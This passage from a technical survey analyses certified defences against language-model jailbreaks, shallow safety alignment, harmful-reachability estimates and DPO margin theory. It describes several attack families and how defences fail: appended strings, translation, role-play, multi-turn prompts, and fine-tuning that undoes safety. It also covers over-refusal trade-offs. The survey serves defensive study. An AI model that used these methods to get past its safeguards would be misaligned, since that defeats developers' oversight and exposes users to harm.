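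Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, independently of the others, it would reject 2% of harmless prompts after 20 checks and 34% after 410. Real errors overlap, so they accumulate more slowly than this. In tests, the method passed 97 to 98% of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts on topics such as Marie Curie and solar energy, which are far from the border between harmful and harmless.

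The guarantee can force erase-and-check to reject harmless prompts that are close to harmful ones. For example, "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a dangerous question when its last word is erased. If the filter correctly flags the shorter question, erase-and-check must also reject the longer one.

Kumar and colleagues also compared their rule, erase-and-check, with a majority vote over the same shortened prompts. When up to 20 tokens are erased, the vote can certify against at most ten added tokens, because more than half of the shortened prompts must look harmful. Erase-and-check certifies against all 20 because only one shortened prompt has to look harmful, but it doesn't guarantee that a harmless prompt will get an answer.

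### SmoothLLM and the fragile attack

The best-known smoothing defence for language models, *SmoothLLM*, assumes that an attack stops working when a few of its characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed this in one family of automated jailbreaks, which append a string of apparent nonsense to a prompt. Their defence randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on all of them, and has a judge decide which responses comply with a harmful request. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority.

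For the proof, they call an appended string $k$-unstable if it fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Under this assumption, they can calculate the probability $\alpha$ that a randomly altered copy defeats the attack, because $\alpha$ depends only on how many of the random changes land in the string. The chance that the vote of $N$ copies also defeats it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

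If a single altered copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha = 0.9$, a vote over ten copies defeats it more than 99.98% of the time. The rate is 83% when $\alpha$ is 0.6 and 37% when it is 0.4, so a vote helps only if a single altered copy usually defeats the attack.

Robey and colleagues' guarantee differs from the certificate for token subsets. For that certificate, the defender measures votes on a given prompt and concludes that no replacement of up to six tokens can overturn them. Robey and colleagues start from a string that already works on the undefended model and calculate how likely the vote is to stop it if it is fragile. Their formula does not rule out a sturdier string of the same length. They tried an attack designed against their defence and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. However, logit pairing in image recognition also looked strong until someone ran a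 longer search.

In tests, the defence reduced the success rate of one such attack from 98% on Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of an attack that writes its prompts in ordinary language, which changing a few characters disrupts less. The defence runs the model once for each copy. It also makes harmless questions harder to read. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. More noise sometimes raised the measured attack success rate, because the model replied that the question was a jumble of words and some judges count that reply as compliance.

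Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption of fragility and found that it fails. On Llama 2, the success rate of the attack fell smoothly as more characters changed, roughly as

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

so it levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. When the random changes formed one continuous patch, a similar curve levelled off at 4.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, in which an attack with at least $k$ changed characters still succeeds with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

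In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a company accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time. The attack-success curve drops below 0.05 once six characters are changed. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacker's string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. There is a 97.8% chance that at least six changes fall in the attacker's string, so a single copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, which by the formula would raise this to about 99.998%.

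The data are not enough to justify that last step, because the definition sets $\varepsilon$ for one attack string at a time, while the curve is an average over many strings. If every string had a 5% chance of surviving each round of changes, the vote would defeat nearly all of them. If instead 5% of the strings always survived and the others never did, the curve would look the same, but those 5% would get past the vote every time. The company would have a defence that fails 5% of the time, with a certified failure rate of about 0.002%. Measuring how much the survival rate varies between strings would show which case is closer to the truth. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters.

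Random character changes produce text that a model has rarely seen. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead proposes voting over rewritten versions that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two methods by scrambling some characters or words, then repairing the text through steps such as spell-checking, translation or summarising. They argue that SmoothLLM and erase-and-check refuse too many harmless requests, while paraphrasing alone lets too many harmful ones through.

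Their guarantee says that the vote refuses with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if a single processed copy leads to a refusal with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

For ten copies and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, this bound is 89%. Lin, Niu and colleagues call it tight, but an exact calculation gives about 70%. The theorem covers only the voting. It takes the refusal rate on the attacked prompt as given and doesn't limit how far an attacker could lower that rate by changing the prompt. To link the refusal rate to the amount of scrambling, they assume that the rate rises by at least a fixed amount for each extra unit of noise. They call that amount a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change and doesn't guarantee that it changes at all.

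Paraphrasing makes a true radius hard to prove. The certificate for token subsets depends on counting how often two prompts produce identical copies. When another language model writes the copies, nobody has a comparable way to count those matches.

### Training a model to vote well on partial prompts

Token-subset certificates require a model that can recognise a harmful request from fragments. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B to do this by hiding a random share of each prompt's tokens and teaching the model to give the right safety label or refusal from the rest. When the model is in use, their method, certified semantic smoothing, keeps the fixed text that the application adds to every prompt, hides some of the user's tokens, and takes a vote. It hides a token by blocking the model's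 attention to it, so the remaining tokens keep their positions.

With 70% of the user's tokens kept, an automated attack's success rate fell from 84.2% on the original model to 1.2%. Reported accuracy on harmless questions was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. Computing all the certificates took about 450 hours of processor time, with 100,000 copies per vote.

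Cheng and colleagues also report that this setting certifies an average of 14.6 changed tokens, but their proof doesn't support that number. It shows that the top class's lead over the runner-up, as a share of the vote, must exceed $2 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is again the chance of a clean copy. The theorem as printed, and the algorithm that computes the radius, require only a lead above $1 - 2\rho$. The difference matters a great deal when copies keep most of the tokens. At 70% kept, the correct certificate covers no changed tokens, because a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complies whenever it sees that token, 70% of the votes switch, and a unanimous refusal becomes compliance.

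Even the weaker condition could not produce a radius of 14.6. With 100,000 unanimous copies and 99.9% confidence, it would allow at most seven.

The fall in attack success to 1.2% is a measurement against a particular attack and doesn't depend on the theorem. The effect on harmless users is less clear. Cheng and colleagues measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they report two scores for the same setting, 94.1% in one place and 67.9% in another. The results with the lower score also show how far a valid certificate might lower accuracy. When the method kept only 10% of the tokens, the MMLU score fell to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping that few tokens is enough to certify about six replacements if the votes are nearly unanimous. A defender could limit the loss of accuracy by using the vote only to decide whether to refuse, then answering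 accepted prompts from the full text.

These methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the proof covers | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token subsets (Levine and Feizi) | Any replacement of up to $r$ tokens | Nothing about the attack | The model sees a small part of the prompt |
| Erase-and-check | Up to $d$ added tokens | A filter that flags the original prompt | Many checks, more false alarms |
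| SmoothLLM | The chance that a vote stops a given attack | The attack fails when $k$ characters change | Several runs, lower accuracy |
| Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate | The same chance | The attack usually fails when $k$ characters change, and the attacker doesn't adapt | The same, plus data on known attacks |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | The chance that a vote refuses | A high enough refusal rate on single copies | Several runs and rewrites |
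| Certified semantic smoothing | Replaced tokens, if fewer than half are kept | Nothing about the attack | Extra training, large votes |

### Attacks outside the edit budget

Proofs that assume nothing about the attack cover only a stated number of token edits, and most known jailbreaks don't work by making a few edits. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 published attacks, 23 of which operate on the prompt as a whole instead of on individual tokens. Some of these rewrite the request, some put it in a fictional role or a persuasive story, and others spread it over several conversation turns.

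A paraphrase or translation can replace nearly every word of a request and keep its meaning. A certificate for six tokens, or even 20, on the English prompts would not have covered the Amharic translations that Qwen mostly answered. Erase-and-check covers only added tokens, so changing even one word of the original harmful request takes the prompt outside the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues list certificates for such changes as future work.

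Role-play can count as added text if the request appears word for word inside the story, but the added blocks are then long. To cover a block of up to 100 tokens before the request and another after it, a defender would have to check about 10,000 versions of the prompt. If the two blocks could be anywhere in a 250-token prompt, including in the middle of the request, the number would rise to roughly 120 million. A conversation over several turns is harder still, because the harmful request may never appear in any one message, in which case erasing text cannot recover it.

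Larger budgets won't fix this, because a certificate protects wrong decisions as well as right ones. If a model complies with a harmful request in Somali on 99% of the masked copies, the formula for token subsets certifies its compliance against any six replacements. The formula also certifies a needless refusal if the model refuses "How to kill a python process" equally often.

As with Lipschitz certificates, a certified refusal covers harmless prompts that are similar to the harmful one. A certificate covering six replacements in "How do I break into my neighbour's car?" would guarantee that the model also refuses "How do I break into my own car?"

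## Does a wide gap at the first word keep the whole answer safe?

The certificates above treat refusal as a single decision, but a language model decides again at every token. The probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is a product, with one factor for each token:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

The logit gap at the first position measures the safety margin for the first token only. If the answer begins with "Sure", the model scores options for the next token with "Sure" already in the text, and refusal may no longer score highest.

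Two invented models show why this matters:

| | Chance of a complying first word | Chance of complying after that word | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Suppose each model has only one refusing and one complying option at each step. The first-word gap is then 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B. Both models give the harmful answer the same total probability, and the sequence margin is about 9.2 for both. After a complying first word, A always goes on to comply, while B returns to refusing 99 times in 100.

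### Where safety training changes a model

Real models resemble A more than B. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer and computed the KL divergence between the two versions of each model at every token of that answer. KL divergence measures how differently two models spread probability over the next token, and is zero if they agree exactly. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment.

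The base models could already finish a refusal if given its first words. Llama's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma's to 85.4%, but those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% when the researchers started the answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal. Li and Liu measured the gap at the position where training changes a model most, so the large increases they found are poor evidence about the gap at later positions.

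Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data give a model no reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In training that scores the model's own answers, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would write next. The result is visible in the chat version of Llama-2, which went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens in place.

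They tested training on the missing cases as a remedy, using safety recovery examples, in which the answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the target was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep its other behaviour stable.

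| Test | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| An automated jailbreak | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the training did spread the change. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test doesn't target over-refusal. The improvement was smallest against the automated jailbreak, which changes the prompt. (Other training can deepen the change too: in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0.)

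Shallow alignment is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues trained the original chat model on 100 harmful examples, six update steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. A modified training objective that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard training. Protecting the first few tokens is therefore useful, but it isn't enough to keep the whole answer safe.

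### Why the change stays near the start

Safety training uses whole refusals, but its effect is concentrated in their opening words. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to how little a model learns from tokens it already predicts well. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of an answer, $1 - p$ is 0.95. Ten words into the refusal, the next word may have a probability of 0.98, which makes $1 - p$ only 0.02.

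They call a model's tendency to continue in the direction its answer has already taken autoregressive consistency. For their theorem they assume a strong form of it: after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. A small change in the model's weights can then alter the probabilities at those positions at a rate of at most

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

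where $C$ limits how fast the logits change with the weights. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the limit grows only gradually as training proceeds.

The assumption doesn't hold literally. On 256 harmful instructions, two base Llama models became more confident after the first few tokens of both refusals and harmful answers, but the average probability settled at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is $C$, which is no tighter than the limit for any token. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe their measurements as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. An average of 0.5 may still combine many nearly certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, in which case the argument would apply to the nearly certain tokens.

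The theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of training steps grows, which in effect limits how far the weights can move in total. The theorem can therefore explain why a modest amount of safety training stays shallow, but it doesn't rule out deep changes from longer training or different data. Recovery examples fit the explanation well. A refusing word is very improbable after a harmful opening, so training pushes strongly towards it wherever it comes in the answer.

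*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation. Early tokens affect the prediction of every later token, so they receive training signal from many parts of the loss, while a late token receives it mainly from its own prediction. Both mechanisms could operate at once.

Lyu and colleagues further argue that depth is an incomplete goal, because a model can abandon a refusal many tokens after starting it. They define a margin for any partial answer $\tau$, written here with refusal first:

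$$m(\tau) = \log P(\text{refusal} \mid x, \tau) - \log P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid x, \tau)$$

This is a sequence margin measured from the middle of an answer. The first-word gap roughly corresponds to an empty $\tau$, and a model is only as firm as its smallest margin among the partial answers it might reach. Models seem to have the information they need to recover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful answers become easier to recognise from a model's internal state as they get longer, provided the state is read at the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn.

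### The harm beneath a refusal

Park and colleagues followed the gap through one answer at a time. Harmful reachability instead adds up the probabilities of all the harmful answers a model could give. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define it for continuations of $L$ tokens:

$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y \text{ harmful}} P(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{40}$ continuations of eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues instead build a bounded tree of continuations. At each step they keep the most probable tokens, stopping when these cover 99% of the probability or when they have two. After eight steps the tree has at most 256 branches. Another language model labels each branch as harmful or safe, and the estimate is the total probability of the harmful ones.

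They applied this to 100 harmful requests and four open models. Under greedy decoding, every model refused every request.

| Model | Estimated harmful reachability, direct requests | Highest estimate over 18 altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |

Hidden harm differs a hundredfold between Llama and Mistral, even though both have perfect refusal records. Mistral had by far the most on direct requests, but both Qwen models had more than Mistral once the requests were reworded (last column). A low probability of harm on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts, for the same reason that a wide gap doesn't imply a large input margin.

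The tree omits many possible answers. If a model opens with "I" 90% of the time, "Sorry" 6% and "Sure" 3%, the limit of two tokens removes "Sure", and the estimate could be zero even though the model starts to comply in 3% of samples. When two tokens are enough to cover 99% of the probability at every step, the tree keeps at least $0.99^8$, or 92%, of the total, but if they cover only 90% at each step, it keeps 43%. Kapoor and colleagues assign the rest to an "unknown" state, so the estimate doesn't count any harm there. The tree also ends after eight tokens, so the judge sees only how an answer opens. This can cause errors in both directions, since some answers that open badly turn into refusals and some that open innocently become harmful.

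To check these estimates, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers to each of 540 altered prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. The rank correlation between the estimated and observed rates of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimates are therefore useful for ranking prompts but less trustworthy as absolute probabilities, particularly for direct requests, which this check didn't cover.

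### Asking again

If a user repeats a prompt with a harmful reachability of $p$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For $p = 0.004$ and $n = 100$, this probability is $1 - 0.996^{100}$, or about 33%. It reaches 95% after 748 samples, compared with 13 samples for a prompt with $p = 0.211$.

If the first word alone decided whether the model complied, a 0.004 probability of complying would correspond to a gap of about 5.5. Halving the temperature would double the gap to 11 and cut the chance of a harmful answer in 100 samples from 33% to about 0.16%. A company can fix the temperature on its own service, but anyone who runs an open model can set it themselves.

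The 33% applies to a single prompt with a probability of 0.004, not to a set of prompts whose average is 0.004. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.4 and the others have zero. The average is the same, but taking 100 samples per prompt would produce a harmful answer for only one of the 100 prompts. Kapoor and colleagues report one figure per model, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

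### Can a prompt always bring the behaviour back?

Repeated sampling leaves the prompt alone. If an attacker can also change the prompt, there is an argument that any remaining probability of bad behaviour is enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and measure a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. They then describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

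$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. A prompt $s$ changes the balance according to Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\text{weight of bad part}}{\text{weight of good part}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Text that the bad part is much more likely to produce than the good part therefore shifts weight to the bad part. Wolf and colleagues call the two parts $\beta$-distinguishable if each further sentence written by the bad part raises the logarithm of the last ratio by more than $\beta$ on average. They also assume that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. Under these assumptions, a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and it needs no more than about

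$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences. From experiments with Llama models they estimate that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ could lie between 18 and 30, and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, the formula gives five sentences for the lower value of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and seven for the higher. So making the bad behaviour 160,000 times rarer adds only two sentences to the guarantee. With $\beta = 20$, two sentences are enough in both cases.

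The formula resembles the certified radius $g(x)/L$, since both divide a margin in log-probability by a rate of change. No change to the prompt within the radius can succeed, whereas some prompt of Wolf and colleagues' length must succeed. A wider margin increases both, but $\beta$ may increase too. In their experiments, $\beta$ was about five times as large for a chat model as for its base model. If safety training doubled $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and multiplied $\beta$ by five, the length at which some prompt must succeed would fall by more than half. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

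How far the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions. A model can always be split into two parts, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of others. The requirement of a non-zero probability is also easy to meet, since softmax gives every token some probability. The stronger assumptions are that the bad part stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Together they come close to assuming that a persistently harmful model is part of the safe one. Someone who thinks safety training can make bad behaviour depend on context, so that it disappears when the context changes, will reject the assumption that the bad part stays bad after every prompt.

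The experiments can't settle this, because nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model. As a stand-in for the bad part, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly. They studied agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which differ from giving dangerous instructions. For agreeableness, their estimate of $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ was three sentences, close to the length at which the chat model's behaviour deteriorated. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and Wolf and colleagues note that longer answers would need scores for larger blocks of text, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A limit on prompt length, or a separate filter, could still block the prompts that the theorem guarantees exist.

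Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, object to treating models as generators of single sentences and work with longer passages instead. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as a particular crime, and a query that asks about it. The attacker may change only the query. They too conclude that jailbreaks can't be prevented, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Wolf and colleagues' mixture. But they assume that after safety training the model can still produce the harmful passages, and that its outputs are still meaningful responses to the concept. A system that gave one fixed refusal whenever it recognised a harmful concept would violate the second assumption.

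### Models that reason before answering

Large reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, so their first generated token usually isn't the start of an answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that most responses to harmful requests opened with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. A gap measured between complying and refusing first words would misclassify many of those refusals.

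Moving the measurement to the first word of the final answer helps, but that gap depends on the reasoning that came before it. If $z$ stands for one possible chain of thought, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(\text{harmful} \mid x, z)$$

Suppose 99% of the chains end with a gap of 6, 1% end with a gap of −6, and the first word of the answer determines whether the model complies. The average gap is 5.9, which corresponds to a 0.3% chance of compliance. The true chance is 1.2%, and most of it comes from the 1% of chains with a negative gap.

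Researchers disagree about where in this process the model decides whether to refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal state. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yang, Yu and colleagues found a sharp fall at the first generated token, relative to ordinary chat models from the same families. The two studies tested some of the same models but measured different internal signals, so where the fall appears may depend partly on the method.

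Changing the first token does affect how often answers are harmful. When Yang, Yu and colleagues made the reasoning begin with a safety-related word such as "Safety", harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion one. They then trained an artificial token for that position, which lowered the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. The trained token also raised over-refusal on XSTest, from 5.2% to 11.6% and from 13.2% to 37.2%, so part of the gain came from the models refusing more prompts overall.

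In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 models were much safer with the chain of thought switched off. They therefore trained reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before starting to reason. They used a safer model to teach a small classifier which requests to refuse, and used the classifier's verdicts as an extra training signal for the reasoning model's internal representation of the prompt. The reasoning model also learned to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason only about the others. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the share that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to refuse fell from 66.0% to 5.4%. With SafeChain, which trains on examples of safe reasoning, it fell only to 45.2%.

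For a model trained this way, the first-token gap could again be informative, because refusals now begin at the first token. But a model can detect harm early and still comply. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a medical model showed signs of a safety concern while reading 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. It showed the same signs for six harmful requests that it then answered. Signs of refusal itself appeared mainly at the start of the answer.

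*ShallowDefend* (2026) places the decision between these extremes, after a short written assessment of the request. Training changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, with the largest change near the token that records the decision, after which the effect fades. That token would be the natural place to measure a gap if the rest of the answer reliably matches the recorded decision.

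A model that decides early may also lose some protection. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the internal state of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to overturn its refusals. This worked in 70% of cases when they removed the chain of thought, but in only 39% when they left the original chain in place. The written reasoning had helped sustain the refusals, and a gap measured before the reasoning began would not have included its effect.

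## What does preference training do to the gap?

Developers commonly use preference training after supervised fine-tuning, so it is one likely source of the wide gaps that Li and Liu measured in aligned models. But its objective has no term for the first word of an answer and sets no minimum margin. It rewards only change relative to the reference model, so a model can score very well on it and still comply with every harmful request.

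### A reward and a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x, y)$. They then train the language model $\pi$ to produce answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

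The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To show that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective, we can solve its formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$, and substitute that into the objective. The reference model cancels, leaving $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is where it is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$.

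Now take a refusal $y_r$ and a compliant answer $y_c$ to the same prompt. In the ratio of their probabilities, $Z$ cancels as well:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}{\beta}$$

The sequence margin after ideal training equals the sequence margin before it, plus the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference model has a sequence margin of −12 on a harmful prompt, so the compliant answer is about 163,000 times as probable as the refusal, and the reward model scores the refusal higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises by 10, to −2, and the compliant answer is still 7.4 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises by 20, to +8, and the refusal becomes the more probable answer. More training at $\beta = 0.1$ wouldn't help, because −2 is the optimum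 under the penalty that limits how far the model moves from the reference.

### The DPO loss

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Its formula for predicting people's choices from differences in reward is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_r \text{ preferred to } y_c) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also works in reverse. If a model is optimal for some reward, then the difference in reward between two answers is $\beta$ times the change in the sequence margin since the reference model. That quantity is the reward margin:

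$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}\right]$$

The DPO loss for the pair is $-\ln \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. Training usually starts from the reference model itself, so $m$ starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693, whether the model initially refuses the prompt or complies with it. Each step pushes the refusal's log-probability up and the compliant answer's down in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as $m$ grows.

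The reward margin that minimizes the average loss depends on the labels. If people would choose the refusal with probability $p$, that margin is $m = \ln(p/(1-p))$. For $p = 0.73$ it is 1, which at $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a shift of 10 nats in the sequence margin (one nat multiplies the odds by $e$). For $p = 0.99$ it is 4.6, or 46 nats. Most data sets label each pair only once, so the data look as if $p$ were 1. Then no finite reward margin minimizes the loss, and a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss by raising the margin for as long as training continues.

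The starting point matters because the push fades as $m$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Sequence margin of the reference model | Reward margin at which refusal draws level | Strength of the push by then (0.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| −30 | 3 | 0.05 |
| −60 | 6 | 0.002 |

So the prompts on which the model most needs to change are those where training runs out of force before refusal catches up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe the same problem as one of margins. They prove that when $\beta$ is very large, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches

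$$\max(0, \; s_{\text{ref}} - s)$$

where $s$ is the model's sequence margin and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. This is the ordinary loss for a classifier with a target margin, except that here the target is the reference model's own sequence margin. If the reference model favours compliance, the target is negative.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the best model under RLHF still favours the worse answer. This claim is stronger than the algebra supports. The link between reward and sequence margin holds whichever answer the model favours, so with enough data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, DPO would reach the same optimum as RLHF. Both methods can leave the model favouring the compliant answer, as they point out for RLHF.

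### In what sense DPO maximises a margin

If no finite reward margin is best, the weights of the network never settle, but the direction in which they move can. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, work out this direction for a simplified version of DPO. They treat the reward margin of training pair $i$ as a linear function of the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$:

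$$m_i \approx \Phi_i \cdot \Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\big(\nabla \ln \pi(y_r \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y_c \mid x)\big)$$

For each weight in the network, the vector $\Phi_i$ contains the rate at which the pair's reward margin grows as that weight increases. DPO then becomes logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, with the vectors $\Phi_i$ as the data points and $\Delta\theta$ as $w$. By a theorem about logistic regression, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is the unit vector $u$ that makes the smallest value of $\Phi_i \cdot u$ as large as possible.

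Suppose a network with two weights is trained on two pairs, with $\Phi_1 = (2, 0)$ and $\Phi_2 = (0, 1)$. At the start both pairs count equally in the update, so the weights move along (2, 1). For each unit of movement, the first pair's reward margin grows by 1.79 and the second's by only 0.45. The first pair soon has a large margin and counts for less in the update than the second. The direction gradually turns towards (1, 2), where both reward margins grow by 0.89 per unit, twice the second pair's initial rate.

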